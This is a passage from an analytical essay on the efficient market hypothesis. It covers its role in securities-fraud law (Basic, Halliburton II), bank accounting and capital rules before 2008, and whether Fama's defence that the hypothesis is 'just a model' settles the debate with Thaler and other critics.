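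Choi (2008), in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*, identifies the semi-strong version of the hypothesis as the most important one for this presumption. The Court required less. In one footnote, it declined to settle the economists' debate and wrote that it "need only believe" that market professionals generally take most of the important public statements into account, and so affect prices. In another, it refused to adopt any theory of how quickly and completely prices reflect information.

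A court can tolerate very large pricing errors because information can "affect" a price without the price "fully reflecting" it. Suppose the drug firm's shares are worth 100 dollars, and a false report about its trial raises them to 118. An investor who buys them overpays by 18 dollars because of the lie. If enthusiasm for drug companies had already raised the price to 150 dollars, and the lie took it to 177, the lie would still cost the buyer 27 dollars, even though the price was already badly wrong. The presumption fails only if the false statement did not affect the price.

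The market could remain misinformed about Basic for 14 months and still be efficient in the semi-strong sense. The denials were public and the merger talks were private, so prices that reflected only public information would have been wrong for as long as the talks stayed secret. The Court admitted that staying misinformed for so long might seem odd for an efficient, "information-hungry" market, and left the point for trial.

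In 2014 Halliburton, an oil services company facing a similar suit, asked the Court to overrule *Basic*. According to the legal news site JD Supra, Halliburton argued that share prices sometimes change dramatically without news and fail to respond quickly to news, and that a single market can process some kinds of information more efficiently than others. JD Supra quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's reply that *Basic* had recognised efficiency as "a matter of degree" rather than assuming a "binary" view of it. It also quotes the Court's observation that even the "foremost critics" of the hypothesis accept that "public information generally affects stock prices".

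Halliburton had largely given up this line of attack by the time of the hearing. Justice Elena Kagan remarks in the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript that the company had never contested that prices generally respond to important new information. The Court was right not to treat the academic criticism as decisive. Shiller and Thaler argue that prices stray from fundamental value, which is consistent with a lie about a drug trial moving the firm's share price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Halliburton II and Market Efficiency* (2014) also defends the Court's undemanding standard and suggests using efficiency only to identify markets in which passive investing is reasonable.

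Three justices would have overruled *Basic*. One of them, Clarence Thomas, wrote that "logic, economic realities" and later decisions had undermined its foundations, The New York Times reported. The majority kept the presumption but gave companies an earlier chance to rebut it. Before a court allows investors to sue as a group, a company can now present evidence that a statement did not affect the price, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Civil Procedure Leading Case*.

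An event study can provide such evidence, and over a single day the choice of pricing model hardly matters. It also partly answers Halliburton's point about different kinds of information, since the company can test the effect of the disputed statement itself. However, a false denial can keep the price from moving, as Basic's allegedly did. Even if the price did not move on the day of the denial, it might have risen had the company told the truth.

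Index funds complicate the presumption. Halliburton's lawyer told the Court that index investors, among others, do not rely on the integrity of the market price. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Mist of Halliburton II* (2014) notes that the majority discussed investors who look for underpriced shares, and Thomas discussed day traders and people who follow price trends, but neither mentioned passive investors. An index fund pays the inflated price like everyone else, without checking it, but it might have bought the share even if its manager had known about the lie, because the share was in the index. Better evidence about market efficiency would not settle whether the fund's investors "relied" on the price, because that depends on what the word means.

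If a court wrongly applies the presumption, a company may have to pay people its statement did not harm, and its current shareholders bear the cost. If a court wrongly refuses it, the victims of fraud may get nothing. An investor who lost 18 dollars on each of 100 shares has lost 1,800 dollars, which is hardly enough to pay for her own lawsuit.

### Bank rules and the crisis of 2008

Bank regulators have much less room for error, because banks invest mostly borrowed money. Skrutkowski argues that the efficient market hypothesis influenced several of the rules that left banks vulnerable in 2008, including those on how banks valued their assets.

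Accountants had long followed the principle of prudence, which Skrutkowski traces to a French trading law of 1673. They recorded current assets, such as goods in a warehouse, at no more than their cost, and wrote them down if their value fell substantially and stayed low. The international standard IAS 39 instead required banks to record the securities they traded at market value. The board that wrote it argued that this would make accounts more accurate, because market prices were the best estimate of what securities were worth. The European Central Bank objected that wide use of market values would let banks overstate their capital, and the European Union at first left out parts of the standard.

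Suppose a bank buys securities for 100 billion dollars, with 94 billion of borrowed money and 6 billion of its own capital. Their price then rises 3 per cent. Under market-value accounting, the bank records a gain of 3 billion dollars. If it borrows that amount to pay its shareholders a dividend, it owes 97 billion. If the securities later fall to 97 billion, its capital is gone. Under the prudence principle, the bank would not have recorded the gain or paid a dividend out of it, so it would still have 3 billion of capital.

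A price error of 6 per cent, which an index investor would hardly notice, equals all the capital the bank started with. A price that is too low can also do harm. Skrutkowski describes how banks that had to record losses rushed to sell before their competitors, which drove prices down further and created new losses. In autumn 2008, the accounting board allowed banks to stop using market values for some of the securities they had been trading.

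The international banking rules of 2004, known as Basel II, let banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed. For traded securities, these models often estimated the spread of future price changes from past ones and assumed it would stay constant. After a few calm years, measured risk and required capital were both low. Basel II also had no rule to protect a bank whose lenders refused to renew its short-term loans. Skrutkowski suggests that regulators may have believed a bank could always sell its assets at a fair price.

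The UK's financial regulator published its own account of the crisis, the Turner Review, in March 2009. It identified a belief in efficient and rational markets as the core of earlier regulation. Ball quotes five propositions that, according to the review, had followed from this belief:

- Market prices are good indicators of economic value.
- Packaging loans into securities that investors can trade has made finance more stable.
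- Mathematical analysis can reliably measure the risks of trading.
- Market discipline can restrain harmful risk-taking.
- Competition will eliminate financial innovations that add no value.

Ball replies that only the first resembles the efficient market hypothesis. He is clearly right about the third. The banks' models needed something close to a random walk, which the hypothesis does not require. Fama himself studied distributions in the 1960s with more extreme price changes than a bell curve predicts.

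Ball also doubts that the people involved believed in efficient markets. Banks lost much of their money on trading desks that existed to profit from mispricing. Regulators who believed that high returns are hard to earn would have asked how some firms kept earning them and been especially suspicious of Bernard Madoff, the fraudster who reported high and remarkably steady returns for years.

These arguments do not settle the first proposition, which market-value accounting depends on. Ball takes the hypothesis to mean only that competition brings the return from using information into line with its cost. That claim can hold in a market whose prices are far from fundamental value, so it cannot justify using those prices in a bank's accounts. Regulators who expected more from the hypothesis could point to Fama's 1970 article, which described the ideal market as one whose prices give accurate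 signals. Ball adds that the hypothesis ignores liquidity, the ease of selling an asset without moving its price. Many credit markets became illiquid in the summer of 2007, when banks most needed to know what their assets were worth.

The hypothesis's influence on the rules is harder to establish than the CAPM's influence on the first index fund, which Vergara-Fernández and colleagues trace through named people, conferences and a bank's decisions. Skrutkowski points to the accounting board's argument about market prices, but he also cites research that attributes the board's decisions to the influence of multinational companies and large accounting firms. His link between the hypothesis and the missing rule on short-term loans is conjecture. Ball points out that prices soared and collapsed in the Dutch tulip trade of 1637 and the South Sea Bubble of 1720, long before anyone had proposed the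 hypothesis. Such episodes therefore do not require it, though it could still have made the crisis of 2008 worse.

Market-value accounting depends on prices staying close to fundamental value even when many banks are selling at once, and a bank cannot survive an error larger than its capital. Its shareholders lose first, although they may already have received dividends from gains that later vanished. Taxpayers bear part of the loss if the government rescues the bank. The later Basel III rules require banks to hold cash and government bonds in case lenders stop renewing their loans to them, which gives banks some time to wait for better prices before selling.

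## Does calling the hypothesis a model settle the dispute?

Savers, courts and banks rely on different parts of the efficient market hypothesis, so it can be wrong in a way that matters to one of them but not to the others. Fama's reply to critics, that the hypothesis is a model and no model is completely true, seems to cover every case.

Fama has said for decades that the efficient market hypothesis is not strictly true. Cliff Asness, a fund manager who was Fama's student and teaching assistant, recalls in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Cliff Asness Believes Markets Are Getting Dumber* (2025) that Fama spent the first two weeks of his course explaining the hypothesis. In the third week, Asness says, Fama told the students that markets were "assuredly not perfectly efficient", and they gasped. Fama (1998) wrote in *Market efficiency, long-term returns, and behavioral finance* that market efficiency,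 like all models, was "a faulty description of price formation".

In 2004 some colleagues thought Fama had softened his position. *As Two Economists Debate Markets, The Tide Shifts* (Hilsenrath, 2004) reports on a conference in Fama's honour, where he presented a paper written with a colleague. According to the paper, poorly informed investors could make share prices "somewhat irrational". Thaler recalled saying, "I guess we're all behaviorists now." Fama answered that he had never believed the pure form of the theory, and that he and his co-author took no position in the paper on how much such investors matter in practice.

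Fama said of efficient markets in a 2016 debate with Thaler, "You know they're not. That's just the model." He added that the question was how inefficient they are. The Financial Times headlined an August 2024 interview with him "Efficient markets is a hypothesis. It's not reality" (reproduced in Jayakumar, *Economist Eugene Fama*). In March 2025 he told the Hoover Institution that his teacher Harry Roberts had taught him that "there's no real theoretical truth out there", only better and worse descriptions.

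Fama has consistently denied that the efficient market hypothesis is literally true. But calling it a model can mean that no theory is completely true, that this one is close enough to the truth for certain purposes, or that economists use it as a standard for measuring real markets. Fama has meant each of these at one time or another, and each claim needs a different kind of support.

### No theory is completely true

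Pointing out that no theory is completely true is enough to answer critics who think one mispriced share refutes Fama's hypothesis. Asness calls the perfectly efficient market "a total straw man" because nobody believes in it.

But this reply contains no claim about markets. It would be just as correct if share prices reflected no information about companies, and only a completely true theory could refute it. It can also be used to defend any theory. Thaler said in 2016 that economists would not get a new overarching theory because they already had one, which "just happens to be wrong". Fama answered, "Like all theories." Thaler could say the same in defence of any behavioural theory that Fama rejects. Ball writes that market efficiency has major limitations "like all good theories", but someone still has to show that it is a good theory.

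Fama does not excuse other models on the grounds that they are only models. Companies often use the capital asset pricing model to estimate the return their shareholders require. If the safe return is 3 per cent and the market is expected to return 8, the model gives 5.5 per cent for a company with a beta of 0.5 and 10.5 per cent for one with a beta of 1.5. The first company would therefore build a factory that earns 8 per cent, and the second would not. Fama told The Joe Walker Podcast that he would never use the model this way, because in the data expected returns look much the same whatever a share's beta. He admires the idea behind the model but called this use of it "terrible in practice". He judged the model by how well it did what people wanted it to do, and critics may judge the efficient market hypothesis the same way.

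### Good enough for what?

Fama makes a claim about the world when he calls the hypothesis a good approximation. By Friedman's criterion, he then has to name a purpose, say how much error that purpose allows, and compare the hypothesis with a rival.

In 2016, he called the hypothesis good for almost every purpose in answer to a question about whether prices are right. He cited its value to investors and how quickly prices adjust to news, but neither shows that the level of prices is right. By the end of his answer, he called it a good working model for "most practical uses", a slightly weaker claim.

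Thaler accepts the model as advice to investors but rejects it as an account of prices. In 2004 he was a principal at a firm that picks shares, but he told Hilsenrath that most of his retirement savings were in index funds. He takes the same view of rational models in general. He tells his management students to ignore sunk costs, meaning money already spent that they cannot get back, and to assume that nobody else does. They can follow both rules without inconsistency, just as someone can buy an index fund without believing that a share's price shows what the company is worth.

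In an interview, Walker asked Fama how close the market is to perfect efficiency for everyone, perhaps 95 or 80 per cent. Fama refused to give a number because he had no data to estimate one from. He preferred to ask who the market is efficient for, and he was willing to guess for a particular group. He said that very few professional investors have information that prices do not already reflect, and that the market is efficient for the general public.

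This is more precise than "almost every purpose", and evidence could contradict it, for example if researchers found that many amateurs beat the market year after year. But Fama considers how many people can beat the market and leaves out the size of the errors in prices. In one market, every price might be within 1 per cent of fundamental value. In another, half the shares might be 50 per cent too expensive, but nobody can tell which half. Both markets would be efficient for everybody in Fama's sense, but only the first would give companies accurate signals.

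He also sometimes applies an investor's tolerance for error to questions about whether prices are right. In 2016 he contrasted systematic evidence against efficiency, such as momentum, with "curiosity items" like the CUBA fund. In 2024 he told Walker that momentum was itself "basically a curiosity item", because it is so short-lived that nobody seems to make money from it, though he still called it a violation of market efficiency. Savers can reasonably ignore a pattern they cannot profit from, but being unprofitable is no reason to dismiss it when the question is whether prices are right.

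Critics may suspect Fama of claiming that prices are right until somebody objects, then retreating to the weaker claim that few people can beat the market. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel compared this tactic to a medieval castle whose owners used the open land, the bailey, in peacetime and withdrew to a tower on a mound, the motte, when attacked.

Hilsenrath quotes a strong 1965 statement by Fama that in an efficient market a share's price "will be a good estimate of its intrinsic value". But that sentence describes an efficient market and leaves open how closely real markets resemble one. In 1970 Fama wrote that he did not expect the hypothesis to be literally true, so he has not retreated on that point. The charge of retreating fits the 2016 exchange better, because when Fama was asked whether prices are right, he answered with evidence about investors and news.

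But Fama does not always fall back on the weaker claim. He told Hilsenrath that one or two enormous successes would have made the internet boom of the 1990s look much less foolish, and that investors could reasonably have expected such successes. In 2025 he told the Hoover Institution that enough companies had survived and become extraordinarily large to make the boom a good investment.

This is a reasonable defence of those prices, and it can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose a hundred internet companies were worth 1 billion dollars each in 1999, and all but one failed. Investors who bought all hundred and received no dividends would have earned 8 per cent a year over the next 15 years only if the survivor ended up worth about 317 billion dollars, so one big success may not be enough. Fama's own warning about hindsight also applies, since it rules out judging the earlier prices by the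 later success of a few companies as much as by a later crash.

Fama also deserves credit for volunteering evidence against his own view, including momentum and the slow response of prices to earnings. Walker asked him about GameStop, a video-game retailer whose share price rose several-fold within weeks in January 2021 as small investors rushed to buy. Fama had not followed the case closely, but he said there was "no doubt that a price can get out of line" in this way. He regards such cases as exceptions, mostly among small companies. Critics can use evidence to dispute this claim about how common large errors are.

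### A standard to measure from

A benchmark does not have to be true, or even nearly true. Mapmakers measure heights from sea level, though most land lies above it. In Chicago Booth's article on Fama's prize, Cochrane describes efficiency as an ideal that real markets can only approach, and says that research can find only how close a given market comes. Thaler agreed in 2016 that Fama had been "the reference point" for behavioural finance. Vuillemey, in *Les marchés financiers sont-ils efficients ?*, adds that even economists who reject the hypothesis can hardly do without it as a benchmark for their own predictions.

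When economists use the hypothesis as a benchmark, they measure how far markets depart from it, and a departure does not refute it. But the hypothesis can be a useful benchmark even if real markets are far from efficient, just as sea level is useful for measuring the height of mountains. Fama told Walker that academics now take efficiency for granted and find it uninteresting to test, but their reliance on it is not evidence that markets are efficient.

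A benchmark can still be a bad one, for instance if nobody can measure how far actual outcomes are from it. This is a serious worry for share prices, because their measured distance from efficiency depends on the pricing model used. Fama wrote in 1991 that precise conclusions about the degree of market efficiency were "likely to remain impossible". He proposed judging the research by how much it had improved economists' descriptions of returns, and by that standard he ranked it among the most successful work in empirical economics. He may well be right, but the improved descriptions include the finding that returns are partly predictable, and Fama and his critics interpret that finding differently.

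*The Econometrics of Financial Markets*, a 1997 textbook by John Campbell, Andrew Lo and Craig MacKinlay, suggests measuring a market's relative efficiency instead of asking whether it is perfectly efficient. An engineer might rate an engine as 60 per cent efficient, meaning that 60 per cent of the energy in the fuel does useful work. Economists could likewise compare the efficiency of two stock exchanges, or of the markets for wheat futures and for wheat delivered today.

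Kenneth French and Richard Roll had made a measurement of this kind in 1986, which Fama described in his 1991 article. They estimated how much of the variance in a share's daily returns comes from temporary pricing errors. Suppose the daily variance is 100 units, of which 90 come from lasting changes in value and 10 from errors that disappear the next day. Over 100 days, the lasting changes add up to 9,000 units, but the errors still contribute only 10, because all but the first and last cancel out. The total is 9,010 units, whereas it would have been 10,000 if all the daily variance had come from lasting changes. We can infer from the shortfall that about a tenth of the daily variance was temporary.

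French and Roll put the temporary part at no more than 11.7 per cent for the average share on the New York Stock Exchange. Some of this arose because recorded prices bounce between what dealers pay for a share and what they charge for it. Correcting for that lowered the estimate to 4.1 per cent for the average share, and from 26.9 to 4.7 per cent among the smallest fifth of companies.

French and Roll looked at periods of no more than six months and so could not detect slow errors, which means these figures do not establish that the market is about 95 per cent efficient. Fama illustrated the Shiller and Summers models with a share whose fundamental value is constant. If its price closes a thousandth of the gap between price and value each day, every price movement is an error or the correction of one. Yet so little of the error reverses over six months that the same calculation would classify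 only about 6 per cent of the daily variance as temporary. A market that behaved this way could therefore be rated nearly as efficient as the one French and Roll measured.

Asness uses a different measure, the gap in valuation between expensive shares and cheap ones. In his data it reached a record in the late 1990s and came close to that level again before the pandemic, which pushed it higher still. He concludes that markets have become "prone to bouts of extreme inefficiency", though he presents this as an opinion without much hard data behind it. Fama says that markets have always looked very efficient and that he sees no improvement or decline. The gap could also widen because investors have good reason to expect faster growth from the expensive companies, so Asness's measure depends on a view of what the shares should cost.

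Relative efficiency is most useful where disagreements about pricing models hardly matter. Economists can compare how long prices took to absorb earnings surprises in the 1980s with how long they take now, and both Fama and Thaler could accept the result. Nobody has found a comparable measure of how far prices are from fundamental value.

### Does it take a model to beat a model?

Fama wrote in 1998 that market efficiency "can only be replaced by a better specific model of price formation", and that evidence must be able to reject the new model too. He complained that critics usually offered only a vague alternative, market inefficiency. If a share price falls back after good news, critics can say that investors overreacted, and if it keeps rising, they can say that investors underreacted. Asness makes a similar point when he jokes that his own field's two leading explanations of momentum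 are that markets underreact to new information and that they overreact to it.

Fama credited two behavioural models with making claims that evidence could reject. In one, by Nicholas Barberis, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, company earnings follow a random walk but investors do not realise it. Suppose a company that has been earning 10 dollars a share reports 11. The best forecast for next year is 11, but investors think the rise is probably temporary, so they expect less and price the shares too low. If the company earns 11 again, they are surprised and the price rises. After several earnings rises in a row, they start to expect further growth and pay too much. In the other model, by Kent Daniel, David Hirshleifer and Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, well-informed investors are too confident in their private information.

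Both models imply that companies whose shares have done unusually well for years before some event should do badly after it. Fama checked this prediction against published studies. Returns reversed after companies issued new shares, moved to a larger exchange or bought other companies. But they continued in the same direction after share splits, spin-offs, proxy contests (fights over shareholders' votes), and the introduction or suspension of dividends. Fama argued that chance would produce such a mixture in an efficient market.

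But an even split is weak evidence for efficiency. If five patterns were ten standard errors above zero and five were ten below, the split would be even, yet the joint hypothesis of efficiency and the pricing model would have failed all ten tests. Fama conceded that an even split among anomalies too large to be due to chance would be a "pyrrhic victory". His main argument was that most of the patterns shrank or vanished when researchers used other reasonable methods. That argument does not depend on whether his critics have a model.

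The 1998 article is also hard to reconcile with what Fama said later. He told Thaler in 2016 that no behavioural pricing model "can be tested front to back", and told the Hoover Institution in 2025 that behavioural finance was just a criticism of efficient markets. When Walker mentioned Shleifer, Fama said he had not seen anything from that school yet, although he had tested one of Shleifer's models 26 years earlier. He may have meant that behavioural economists have no general model of what every share should return. If so, Thaler gave a good reply in 2016 when he said that neither side had such a theoretical model. Fama agreed that nobody could derive his own three- and five-factor models from first principles.

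Fama's principle is a sensible rule for deciding which model to keep using, but a bad rule for deciding what to believe. Astronomers knew for more than fifty years before Einstein that Newton's theory, applied to the known planets, gave the wrong orbit for Mercury. They kept using the theory because they had nothing better, but they did not have to believe its figures for Mercury. Similarly, a critic can say that a fund with 100 dollars of holdings is not worth 170 without having a theory of how investors think.

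People can also stop relying on a model without adopting another. A bank that doubts market prices can hold more capital, regardless of why it thinks they are wrong. Thaler compares behavioural economics to engineering, in which bridge-builders start from physics and add what the simple theory leaves out. He does not expect a revolution like the one Copernicus began.

The demand for a model is more reasonable when the critic wants to forecast prices. Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a co-author of the 1997 textbook, offered one possible rival in 2004 with his adaptive markets hypothesis. He told Hilsenrath that his teachers had drilled market efficiency into him and that it took him five to ten years to change his views. In his account, investors rely on rules of thumb that they learn by trial and error, and competition drives out those whose rules stop working. He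 compares groups such as pension funds, hedge funds and dealers to species. A market becomes more efficient when many of them compete for few opportunities, and less efficient when conditions change and the old rules no longer fit. Friedman had used a selection argument to defend the theory of the firm, but Lo makes the selection process part of his theory, as Koopmans had said economists should.

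If Lo is right, market efficiency should rise and fall over time. He measured how strongly each month's return on the American market was related to the next month's, using rolling five-year periods between 1871 and 2003. The relation strengthened and weakened, and by this measure the market was more efficient in parts of the 1950s than in the early 1990s.

Lo's hypothesis could also explain why the drift after earnings announcements has shrunk, since traders may have learned to exploit it. But the hypothesis is too easy to apply after the event. Lo can say that competitors arrived when a trading strategy stops working and that they left when it revives. Economists could test the hypothesis by recording how much money follows a strategy and predicting that its returns will fall as that amount grows and recover when the money leaves. Even then, Jensen's version of the efficient market hypothesis,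 with costs that change over time, would predict some of the same results. Lo's hypothesis also provides no formula for what a share should cost, so it cannot settle whether prices are right.

### Where Fama and Thaler still disagree

Fama and Thaler do not disagree about using the hypothesis as a guide for savers. In its notes to *Eugene Fama on 60 Years of Finance Research* (2026), the Becker Friedman Institute calls the hypothesis the theoretical foundation for passive investing, although Sharpe's arithmetic supports index funds without relying on it. A saver has a clear purpose, does not need accurate prices, and is choosing between an index fund and an active fund that may charge 1 per cent a year more. For her, "false but good enough" is a sufficient defence of the hypothesis.

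The defence also works for people who value one asset by comparing it with others. Suppose a drug firm's share costs 100 dollars and will be worth 118 next week if trial results are good and 82 if they are bad. A contract pays 18 dollars if the results are good and nothing if they are bad. A trader can produce the same payments by borrowing 41 dollars and buying half a share for 50. If the results are good, her half-share is worth 59 dollars, which leaves 18 after she repays the loan. If they are bad, it is worth 41, which leaves nothing. She put in 9 dollars of her own, so the contract should cost 9 dollars.

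Vuillemey argues that valuing assets becomes almost impossible if we allow unexploited arbitrage opportunities. But this calculation requires only that traders exploit such opportunities, so it would give the same answer even if the share were worth 50 dollars and everyone had overpriced it.

The two men disagree about how far prices lag behind news and how much the lag matters. Fama already accepts that prices do not adjust completely at once, so calling the hypothesis a model adds little. Event studies can narrow this disagreement.

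Calling the hypothesis a model helps least with the question on which Fama and Thaler disagree most, whether prices are close to fundamental value. Fama cannot call prices a good approximation of value without saying how much error he would allow. In 2016 he dismissed Black's factor of two as crazy but gave no figure of his own. Thaler accepts Black's figure as his definition of efficiency, and many prices may meet it. The two could therefore agree about the size of most errors and still disagree about whether to call the market efficient.

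Fama would also have to limit what counts as a good reason for a price, because otherwise he could explain any price by assuming that investors' tastes produce it. He has suggested that people may simply dislike value shares, and he says that economists do not argue about tastes. Asness and John Liew reply in Institutional Investor that a market which efficiently reflects irrational desires should not count as efficient.

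Fama puts the burden of proof on his critics when he asks for a better model, and Thaler puts it on Fama when he generalizes from Palm and the CUBA fund to prices in general. It would be fairer to put it on whoever wants to act on a claim about prices. Someone who asks for other people's money to bet against a share should have to show that it is mispriced. Company managers who use their share price to decide whether to build a factory need evidence that the price is about right.

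Since neither side can measure fundamental value, managers will rarely have that evidence, but they can check how much a mistake would matter. The factory that would earn 7 per cent looked worth building when the company's shares sold for 200 dollars, but building it would be a mistake if the shares were worth only 100. Black's definition allows an error of almost that size, so the managers should not rely on the price alone.

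Regulators who want to act against a bubble have to show that prices are wrong and that they can recognise this in time. Thaler said in 2016 that he would have gently raised lending requirements in cities such as Las Vegas and Scottsdale, where house prices looked high. Fama thought policymakers would almost surely do more harm than good. Thaler could be right about house prices and Fama about policymakers, because officials can misjudge prices even when they are badly wrong. Whether the efficient market hypothesis is a model does not affect how well officials judge prices. Bank regulators can partly avoid the problem by requiring more capital at all times, because they can do that without knowing which prices are wrong.
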